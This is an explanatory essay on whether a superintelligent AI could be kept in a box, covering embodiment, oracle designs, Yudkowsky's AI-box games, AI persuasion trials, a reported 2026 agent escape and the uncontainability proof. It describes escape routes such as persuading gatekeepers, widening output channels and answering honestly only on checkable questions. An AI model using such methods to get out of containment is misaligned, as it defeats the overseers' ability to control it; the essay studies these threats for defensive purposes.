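# Whether a superintelligent AI could be kept in a box, and what senses and a body have to do with it

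## The box, the senses and the body: what the question asks

AI boxing is the proposal to isolate a powerful artificial intelligence so that it can do no damage even if its goals turn out to be bad. In the usual version, which Bloom and Multicore describe in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the AI can interact with the world only through limited communication with a human contact. The familiar worry is that a very clever machine might find a way out or talk somebody into releasing it.

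A different doubt comes from theories of embodiment, according to which a mind needs a body to develop. If human-level intelligence comes only from years of handling things, moving about and seeing what happens, a machine that has always been in a box may never become intelligent. Any machine that did become intelligent must at some time have been able to touch the world, which the box was supposed to prevent.

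### The terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would outperform the best human brains. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and nobody can hold a conversation with them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also chose to measure intelligence purely by a system's outputs, leaving aside whether it is conscious or "really" understands. That choice is useful here because it turns the question about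 bodies into one about what a bodiless machine could do.

A box is any arrangement that isolates an AI and limits what passes in and out of it, such as a locked room holding a computer with no network connection. A channel is any route by which information or influence enters or leaves the box, such as a keyboard, a screen or a memory stick that somebody carries across the room. Channels differ greatly in how much they carry. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) pointed out that if a teacher could reach a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information conveyed could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

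Senses are the channels that bring an AI data about the world. Cameras and microphones are senses, and so is text, since an AI can learn from a newspaper that it rained in Lisbon. Manipulators are what an AI uses to change the world directly. A robot arm is a manipulator, and a program that can open the valves of a waterworks has manipulators too.

Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them. A robot vacuum cleaner has a simple body that senses when it bumps into a chair leg and then turns. A computer-controlled character that finds its way around the walls of a simulated house is also embodied. A security camera bolted to a wall is not, because it senses its surroundings but doesn't act on them.

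Grounding is the link between symbols and the things they stand for. A parent who holds up a cup and says "cup" is giving a child that link. Someone can learn many facts about saffron from cookbooks, such as that it goes with rice, but if they have never seen, smelled or tasted it, their link between the word and the spice is much weaker. People who think that a mind needs a body often give grounding as the reason.

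### Four arrangements

Some boxes are stricter than others, and people often disagree about them because they are picturing different ones. Most boxes fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What comes in | What goes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | Nothing | Nothing | A computer running in a vault |
| Senses only | Data about the world | Nothing | A computer that receives live video and has no screen or speaker |
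| Senses and words | Data about the world, and questions | Text or speech, to a person | A machine that answers typed questions |
| Senses and manipulators | Data about the world, including the results of the machine's own acts | Direct changes to the world | A robot, or a program that runs a laboratory |

The sealed machine is a limiting case. Chalmers observes that an AI must have some effect on people to be of any use or interest, and that they must at least be able to observe it. This also applies to the machine with only senses, since an engineer who opens it up to see what it has worked out creates a channel outward.

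Words need an arrangement of their own because they fall between the others. A sentence on a screen moves nothing itself, but the person who reads it may act on it. This arrangement includes an oracle, which is an AI allowed only to answer questions, and the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it. Turing had already written that the orders a machine without limbs can obey are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", and he gave doing its homework as an example.

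A machine can also move from one arrangement to another. Engineers might train a robot and then disconnect its arms. Chalmers imagines the reverse, where AI systems begin in isolation, then get limited communication with people if they seem benign, and only later are connected to bodies in our world.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave this subject much of its vocabulary, treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarizes his scheme and defines boxing as physical or informational containment that includes "limiting sensors and actuators" (actuators is the engineering term for manipulators). A commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that physical containment lets the AI act only through a specific set of actuators,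 so its keepers take away things like robotic arms.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* defines boxing slightly differently, as minimising the interaction between the AI and the outside world. It puts limits on the AI's information under another of Bostrom's headings, "stunting", which means deliberately holding down the AI's abilities. This leaves it somewhat unclear whether blindfolding an AI counts as boxing or stunting. The distinction hardly matters for most purposes, and it disappears if a mind has to act in order to learn, because taking away an AI's robot arm while it is still learning would then stunt it just as taking away its library would.

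### Where the ideas came from

Both halves of the question go back to Turing. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he proposed that engineers program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. The child machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing was not very concerned about this. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education can succeed provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. A machine with only senses would not meet that condition.

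Turing guessed that the brain uses only a very small fraction of its storage for the higher kinds of thinking, and most of it, probably, for keeping visual impressions. He thought a machine with about a billion bits of storage ought to manage the imitation game, his test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers, "at any rate against a blind man".

At the end of the paper, Turing asked where to begin. He reported that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it to understand and speak English as a child learns, by pointing at things and naming them. The second approach is grounding, though Turing did not use the word. Neither approach, as he described them, gave the machine hands. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

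Turing raised the worry about control in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that a thinking machine might come to think more intelligently than people do. Turing expected the human species to feel greatly humbled even if people kept the machine subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the reason to expect the gap to grow large. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would design better machines, which would design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so he was evidently picturing a machine that talks. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper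 quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Chalmers saw a body as a source of danger. He argued that AI systems that share a physical environment with people might compete with them for space and energy, and could injure them directly. He therefore suggested building the first AI systems inside simulated worlds, ideally "leakproof" ones from which nothing could escape.

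Bostrom's work contains both sides of the difficulty. In the 1998 paper he suggested that, given enough computing power and the right programming, machines could learn as a child does, by interacting with human adults and with objects around them. They would need rich sensory input, which he thought video cameras, microphones and touch sensors could easily provide. Robot limbs and a speaker could add "an interactive element". His book, published sixteen years later, describes a box that takes such limbs away. The two passages don't contradict each other, because the first is about how to make a superintelligence and the second is about how to survive it, but anyone who wanted to do both would have to decide when to remove the limbs.

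### The argument from embodiment

Set out in steps, the challenge to boxing runs like this:

1. A mind reaches human-level intelligence only by acting in the world and sensing what follows.
2. An AI in a box cannot act in the world.
3. So an AI that is in a box for the whole of its existence never reaches human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence.
4. So if a box does hold a superintelligence, that AI was not boxed while it learned, and it may already have had the means to do harm.

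Step 3 follows from the two premises, and step 4 mostly restates the same conclusion in reverse. But the last clause of step 4 gets from "it had manipulators" to "it was dangerous" only if we also assume that manipulators good enough for learning were good enough for harm, and that the AI was already clever while it still had them. A machine that stacks wooden blocks in a nursery is acting in the world, but it is not obviously able to hurt anyone.

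Whether step 2 is true depends on the kind of box. It is plainly true of a sealed machine and of a machine that has only senses. It is less clearly true of a machine that has senses and can also talk, because asking a person a question and hearing the reply is arguably a way of acting and sensing the result. If conversation counts as action, the argument doesn't apply to a talking machine, but only because that machine can already act on the world outside its box.

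There are at least three other ways to answer the argument. One is that the AI could learn with a body first, then lose its manipulators and go into the box before it becomes dangerous. This answer accepts the first three steps and disputes only the troubling part of the fourth.

Or the AI might learn what it needs from the many books, films and laboratory notes in which people have recorded their experience of acting in the world. This would be passive learning, meaning learning from data that the learner had no part in choosing or causing. Someone who takes this view denies that the learner itself has to do the acting in step 1.

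The AI could instead learn with a simulated body, pushing objects around a simulated room, as Chalmers proposes. It would act in a simulated world without having access to ours, so the word "world" would mean different things in steps 1 and 2.

How much this matters depends on how strong a claim about bodies one starts from. The strong embodiment thesis is that human-level intelligence cannot arise without a body, roughly as a person cannot learn to swim without water. The weak thesis is that a body helps, roughly as living in France helps a person learn French. Only the strong thesis supports step 1. On the weak thesis, a boxed AI might need more time or data, or might end up with odd gaps in its knowledge, but it could still become superintelligent. Its builders would also be continually tempted to loosen the box to speed up its development. Language models, which are programs that learn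 from text and have no bodies, are an obvious test case for the strong thesis.

Even the strong thesis, as stated, allows the body to be simulated. Ruling out the simulated room would require the stricter view that the body must be physical and in the physical world.

Needing a body to learn is also different from needing a body to act. A mechanic who becomes paralysed at fifty still knows how to mend an engine and can talk an apprentice through the job. She may well have needed her own hands to learn the skill, but she can now use it through someone else's. For an AI, the need for a body to learn affects whether a superintelligence could arise inside a box, and the need for a body to act affects what it could do from there.

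An AI might need a body to act but not to learn, or to learn but not to act. In the first case, boxing looks about as good as it ever could, because the AI can become superintelligent from books and video inside the box and stays harmless without a body. Boxing looks about as bad as it could in the second case, since the AI has to develop outside the box and, once inside, can still get things done by talking to whoever sits at the screen.

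## The answer-only machine and its gatekeeper

An oracle has no manipulators, but people build one to use its answers, and using them changes the world. Its safety depends on how much its answers can change and on whether the gatekeeper can resist the oracle.

### Safety against usefulness

A perfectly safe box is easy to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, point out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that engineers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", since nobody could use a cure for cancer it discovered. The people who pay for a superintelligence want it to have large effects, so they will want to open a channel between it and the outside world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, asking the AI to invent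 a new technology opens a very wide channel, and the person who carries out its instructions acts as its arms and legs.

Checking the invention first would help if people could do it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to inspecting a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick the inspectors.

Chalmers came to a similar conclusion about his simulated worlds. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk he gave that year, in which he presented them as both the safest and the most plausible route to superintelligence. One of his conditions was "no red pills", after the pill that lets a character in the film *The Matrix* leave a simulated world. By 2010 he thought a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. The people who run the simulation can always open it, so an AI that talks to them only has to persuade them to, which it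 could try by describing the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save.

Chalmers thought the AI might get out without talking to anyone. If it had read human books, it could work out much of human psychology and then act in a way that would lead the people watching to release it. So he wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out. The AI should learn as little as possible about people, and its world should contain few hints that anybody designed it.

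This is a much stricter box than one that only takes away the robot arms, because it also keeps the AI from sensing our world. That makes the AI much less useful, since an AI that has never come across a human liver can't advise anyone on liver disease. Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, before the AI is far beyond human ability.

The oracle is a compromise that accepts some leakage in return for answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines the design, and Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the precautions. The keepers could put the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give it no control over moving parts and surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. They could reset it after each question to make long-term planning harder.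 They could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, because a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one.

Armstrong expects less from restricting what the oracle learns. A superintelligence could deduce a great deal from the question itself, and the people asking wouldn't know how much they had revealed. He and Chalmers disagree here, and for an oracle Armstrong seems to be right, because even a request for help with a bridge tells the oracle something about the world.

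Armstrong argues that a box is a worthwhile precaution even if a superintelligent oracle could talk its way out. The box still rules out the many other ways in which an AI with access to factories could escape. A safe oracle is also easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. For example, libertarians and communists would want a free-ranging AI to have very different values, but they could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

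Armstrong calls oracles "strictly safer" than AIs without such limits. That holds if we compare the same AI with and without its manipulators. It is less obvious if people trust a boxed machine with more decisions because it is boxed. Armstrong also warns that society could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to turn it off. He expects most further progress to come from work on the AI's motives. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, takes a similar approach.

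The companion paper also has a short reply to the embodiment thesis. Armstrong notes that an AI could have a body inside the box and deal with the outside world only through questions. For example, a robot in a sealed laboratory could drop cups and stack crates all day while its keepers passed it typed questions. This counts against the premise that a boxed AI cannot act in the world, because the laboratory is part of the world. However, the robot might not learn enough from one room, since it would learn a lot about cups but nothing first-hand about weather or crowds.

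Few developers are attempting anything so strict. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the debate about boxing "rather quaint", because companies connect their AIs to the internet as fast as they can. An assistant is worth more if it can read a customer's email. In 2026 developers reported that AI agents had got out of closed training and test environments, as Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, though none of these agents was superintelligent.

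### How much an answer can carry

One of Armstrong's suggestions is to limit the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The oracle would then need much longer to persuade anybody of anything.

One yes-or-no answer can distinguish two messages, two answers can distinguish four, and *k* answers can distinguish 2^*k*. Twenty answers can distinguish 2^20 messages, or 1,048,576.

Small changes to the rules let the oracle send much more information. If "undetermined" is allowed as a third option, twenty answers can encode any one of 3^20 messages, or about 3.5 billion. An oracle that gives a probability to three decimal places can choose from about a thousand replies, so two replies carry about as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers.

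A page of text carries far more information. Suppose the page has 500 words and the writer has only two sensible choices for each word, which is surely an underestimate. There are then 2^500 possible pages, a number with 151 digits.

The narrow channel is safer, but it makes the oracle far less useful. Chemists with a list of a million candidate drugs could find the best one in twenty questions by halving the list each time. If the best drug isn't on the list, they could make the oracle spell out a new recipe. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to choose one of 32 symbols, so a page of 3,000 characters would take 15,000 answers, or 250 hours at one a minute. By then the AI would have sent out a full page of whatever it chose to write, so the channel protects people only as long as they use it sparingly.

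Counting messages also doesn't account for what people do with them. If an oracle answers "yes" when asked whether a vaccine is safe, a billion people could be given it. But the questioner picks the subject, and it would be hard for an oracle to use twenty answers about the load on a bridge to plead for its release.

Armstrong proposes testing a random sample of the oracle's answers to questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. The testers would choose the sample only after the oracle had answered, so that it couldn't tell which answers they would check. If all of a thousand tested answers were correct, the error rate on questions of that kind would probably be below 0.3 per cent. But the questions most worth asking a superintelligence are the ones people can't solve, and an oracle that can tell the difference could be honest only about the ones people can solve.

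### The role-play games

Many people have told Yudkowsky that an AI with nothing but words could not persuade them to release it, because they would simply keep refusing. Yudkowsky (2002) responded by offering a bet. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper $10.

The first two games had only two fixed rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards, which he says he had already followed of his own accord:

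- The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including dropping out of character.
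- The AI player decides how any test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that here it is, and the gatekeeper can still refuse.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so that July, for a stake of $20. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, for a total of three wins in five. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

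Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, with no time limit and against gatekeepers he had approached himself. The *AI boxing* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, reports that he and Corwin won on "many - but not all" occasions, but gives no separate score for Corwin. Others have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in.

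If the players reported them honestly, these results refute the claim that no words could move a person who has firmly resolved to refuse. But they are useless for estimating how often persuasion would succeed. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was far from random, because at first he played only against people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine a machine persuading them, while the later players were curious and had money to lose. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

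The secrecy weakens the evidence more than the small numbers do. Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts because he thought anyone who read one would say they wouldn't have fallen for that, and he is probably right that they would. But without transcripts nobody can tell whether the winning argument would work outside a game. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky, lists one that wouldn't, in which the AI player argues that a win would make more people take the dangers of AI seriously. A gatekeeper who cared about those dangers might well agree, knowing that there was no AI in the box and that giving in would cost $10.

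The article also quotes Russell Wallace, a gatekeeper who won. He treated whether to release the AI as a serious question throughout, but said that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

Other features of the games make the AI player's task harder than a superintelligence's would be. The player is only human and may have just two hours, whereas a real oracle could have years. Under the rule about blueprints, a gatekeeper who built whatever the AI designed but kept the box shut would win the game, even though on Yudkowsky and Soares's account that gatekeeper would already have lost everything that mattered.

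### Controlled trials of persuasion

There is now much better evidence about how well AI systems persuade people, though not about whether they could persuade a gatekeeper to release them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In chats that lasted nine minutes on average, one of 19 language models tried to persuade each participant of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The leading models shifted opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up with people who had talked to one of the models, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

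In the trials, packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better than giving the models personal information about the participant, which added less than one point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Armstrong had imagined a different approach, in which an oracle guesses each gatekeeper's weaknesses and finds the right argument for that person.

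*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and they included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Some of these debaters returned for a second round after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

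| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the coached debaters' own study, and the others from an average over three studies.

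Narrowing the channel, by limiting how much an AI can write and how fast, makes it less persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The restricted AI still wasn't harmless, since it shifted opinion about as much as some of the best debaters in the world.

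### From changing a mind to opening a box

The participants were giving opinions on a policy, with no consequences for themselves, rather than guarding anything. A gatekeeper who moves from 20 to 32 on a 100-point scale of willingness to release the AI is still refusing. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, but few of them can have held their views as firmly as a gatekeeper trained for the job. They also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, which a gatekeeper always would.

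In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a chat with an AI. The chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The changes in opinion were mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. If gatekeepers respond similarly, the most worrying one is someone who already half believes that the AI deserves its freedom or could end a famine. That would be a reason to choose gatekeepers carefully and to keep checking what they think.

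Training might help as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had played the part of a language model going through its training had 42 per cent lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI than a control group. Delay might also help, since in the comparison with skilled persuaders, the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If people had to wait months after last talking to the AI before they could open the box, much of that effect would wear off, but the AI couldn't be used for anything that needed a quick release.

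Spotting lies looks less promising as a defence. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

The AI's great advantage is that it can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a gatekeeper has a one in a thousand chance of giving in on any given day. Over ten years of daily conversations, the chance of giving in at least once is 1 − 0.999^3650, or about 97 per cent. If release required two gatekeepers to give in on the same day, and each decided independently, the chance would drop to about 0.4 per cent. The second gatekeeper could read the transcripts without talking to the AI, so the AI couldn't tailor its case to someone it didn't know was there. But two people who read the same very good argument are not deciding independently, and nobody has measured how good a superintelligence's arguments would be.

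## A proof that containment cannot be computed

Because an AI might persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, a program could do the gatekeeper's job instead. The program would check the AI's code before anyone ran it and block the AI if running it would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can do this correctly for every possible AI, and they concluded that containment is impossible. The proof is sound, but it rules out only perfect prediction of harm, and most boxes don't rely on prediction.

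### The halting problem

A program that adds two numbers and prints the total soon stops, or "halts", while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. The halting problem is to find a method that determines in finite time, for any program and input, whether the program will halt.

Running a program and waiting can't always show whether it will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues give examples from a family of very simple machines. One with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. Another, with six states, takes more than 10^36,534 steps to stop, so it would still be running after a century.

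Reading the code may not help either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose it halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture. So although the program is clear and only a few lines long, nobody knows whether it halts.

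Turing proved in 1936 that no general method exists for deciding whether a program will halt. If someone had written a program that could do this, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. It then loops forever if Halt outputs yes, and stops at once if Halt outputs no.

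Contrary can take its own text as input. If Halt then predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs for ever, and if Halt predicts that Contrary will run for ever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so a Halt that is always right cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, which means that no single method always finishes with the right answer, although many individual programs are still easy to judge.

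### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same result to harm:

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always answers correctly whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans.
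3. *T* only calculates, so it hurts nobody while it runs. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* halts, and otherwise harms no one.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", *T* halts on *I*. If the answer is "harmless", *T* runs for ever.
5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

If *T* searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then HaltHarm is dangerous only if the conjecture is false. A checker that could always tell whether a program is dangerous could therefore also settle the conjecture.

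The core of this argument predates the worry about superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, traces it to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

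### From harm to containment

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Their control program needs a function called Harm to test whether the machine would cause harm, and it blocks the machine or lets it run depending on the result.

To connect "every possible program" with a superintelligence, the proof assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run, receives the state of the world as its input, and has at least one instruction that harms people. Since the machine might run any program, a checker would have to judge every program correctly.

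A simple checker could monitor a simulation of the AI for harmful behaviour. But Iyad Rahwan, one of the co-authors, explains in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that if the checker produces no output, nobody can tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has already stopped to contain it.

Containment in this sense is much more demanding than keeping an AI in a box. A computer buried in concrete fails the definition, because the concrete also blocks harmless things the AI might have done. The 2021 version of the paper begins its argument by supposing that a perfect box already exists, and asks whether experts who tested the AI inside could ever be certain that it was safe to let out. On that reading, the theorem is about when to open the box. The title doesn't suggest this, though the summary changed from calling "such containment"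 impossible in the 2016 preprint to calling "total containment" impossible in the journal.

### Judging one AI instead of all of them

The theorem covers all possible programs, but the people who run a box have to judge only one AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, is pessimistic about controlling AI, yet he accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". CSER points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

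Alfonseca and colleagues can answer that a superintelligence is a special case. If an AI will run any program it finds in its input, and its harmful instruction stays available throughout, then the checker has to deal with every possible program even when there is only one AI. This is correct, and it makes their argument stronger than the comparison with Pythagoras suggests, but it depends on the AI being built that way. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and doubts that one which ran them indiscriminately would deserve to be called superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program, but usually has reasons for choosing which ones.

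Yampolskiy doubts that engineers will take the trouble. He estimates that about 1 per cent of AI researchers work on safety. He calculates that even if each of them were ten times as productive as their colleagues, there would be at most a 9 per cent chance that the first AI with general intelligence had been designed for safety from the start. Otherwise, people would face what he calls an arbitrary AI. This may be a good reason to worry, but "arbitrary" no longer means what it does in Rice's theorem. A carelessly built AI is still one particular program, and the theorem doesn't show that nobody can judge it. It might still be too complicated to judge in practice, which CSER accepts is a serious source of risk.

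### Refusing every doubtful case

The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, but it also rejects some harmless ones. Engineers already use checkers like this. The eBPF verifier, for instance, admits small programs that extend the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that never approves a harmful program must also fail to approve some safe ones. For any such checker, one can write a program that searches for a proof that the checker approves it and does harm if it finds one. Approving this program would make it harmful, so the checker can't approve it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe even though the checker doesn't approve it. The checker fails to approve infinitely many such safe programs.

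Programs that a checker cannot classify as safe or unsafe may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language, and cautious methods certified 98.2 per cent of them as safe or unsafe without error. A superintelligence wouldn't write its programs at random, but an AI that tried to exploit this kind of checker could only make it reject more programs, which would make the checker less useful but no less safe.

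Alfonseca and colleagues reply that methods for proving software correct work only on restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and they think a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could never be so restricted. If they are right, a cautious checker would refuse every AI worth having. But this is a forecast about engineering, and their theorem doesn't prove it. In 2021 they added that approximate methods might make the error rate as low as anyone liked, but never zero. They don't mention that all the remaining errors could be false alarms.

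### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for longer than 2^*m* steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself forever. So the halting problem is decidable for a real computer, and so is the question of whether it will ever carry out a given harmful instruction.

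Finite memory helps the checker much less than it seems to. Even 300 bits, too few to store a typical sentence, have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Alfonseca and colleagues can fairly reply that the work of checking grows without limit as the machine grows. Pérez-Acle proves a more exact result, again using a contrary program, which runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If programs may run for an hour, a checker that is always right must spend roughly an hour on some of them, so it can't reliably be faster than running the program in isolation and watching.

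Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose changing the AI instead of the checker. They would build it from parts that engineers have already proved safe and force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. Checking every possible input would still take far too long, so they also suggest a filter, a second program that judges each finished output and replaces any bad one with something harmless. The filter doesn't need to predict what the AI will do, but somebody has to specify what counts as a bad output, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty.

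Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system isn't enough if the system can rewrite itself. The objection rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds for finite systems of all sizes. But an AI shut inside one computer can't outgrow that computer's memory, so rewriting itself only moves it among the same 2^*m* states. The objection therefore seems weaker for a boxed AI than for one that can move to larger machines.

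### Blocking without predicting

Keepers can unplug an AI's network cable without knowing whether it would have used the connection for harm, just as a locked door works without a forecast of what the person behind it will do. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider studied which security rules various mechanisms can enforce. A checker that only reads code in advance can enforce only decidable rules. A monitor that watches the program run and steps in can enforce some undecidable ones, such as "never open the safe", because it only has to block the attempt.

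Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that this works only if the keepers can list the forbidden acts. A monitor can watch for a definite event such as the opening of a safe, but any number of innocent-looking acts can lead to harm, so the monitor might have to predict their consequences after all. They could also say that a box that blocks everything gives up the AI's benefits, the trade-off that oracles were meant to ease. Both points are reasonable, but neither uses the halting problem, and people had made both about boxes long before the theorem.

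### Taking away the manipulators

One step of the proof depends on manipulators. *T* does no harm while it runs because a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is, as Alfonseca and colleagues write, "isolated from the external world". All the harm comes from the instruction HarmHumans, which they assume the superintelligent machine has.

If the machine has no program that can harm people, because it is a computer in a vault with no screen, speaker or arms, then nobody can write HaltHarm for it. A checker that always answers "harmless" would be right every time, and Rice's theorem would not apply, because harming people is a property that none of the machine's programs has.

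It would still be impossible to predict in general what such a machine will think of. If we replace HarmHumans with an instruction that writes a harmful plan into a file which *T* can't touch, the same five steps prove that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever write the plan. But taking away the manipulators makes this prediction unnecessary for as long as the plan stays in the file.

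Taking away the machine's senses has no such effect. HaltHarm receives *T* and *I* as data, but Pérez-Acle builds the same problem into the program itself. A machine that has never received information about the world is therefore just as hard to check.

If a machine can talk, and at least one text would lead its readers to do harm, then "print that text" can replace HarmHumans and the theorem again holds in full. Computability theory can't determine whether such a text exists, because that depends on the readers.

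### Later impossibility results

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sorted several dozen such results by the kind of obstacle involved. They put "uncontainability" among the limits of deduction, along with the halting problem, and concluded that such limits rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. That seems about right for the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, which rules out a perfect general test for harmful AI but doesn't show how good an imperfect one could be.

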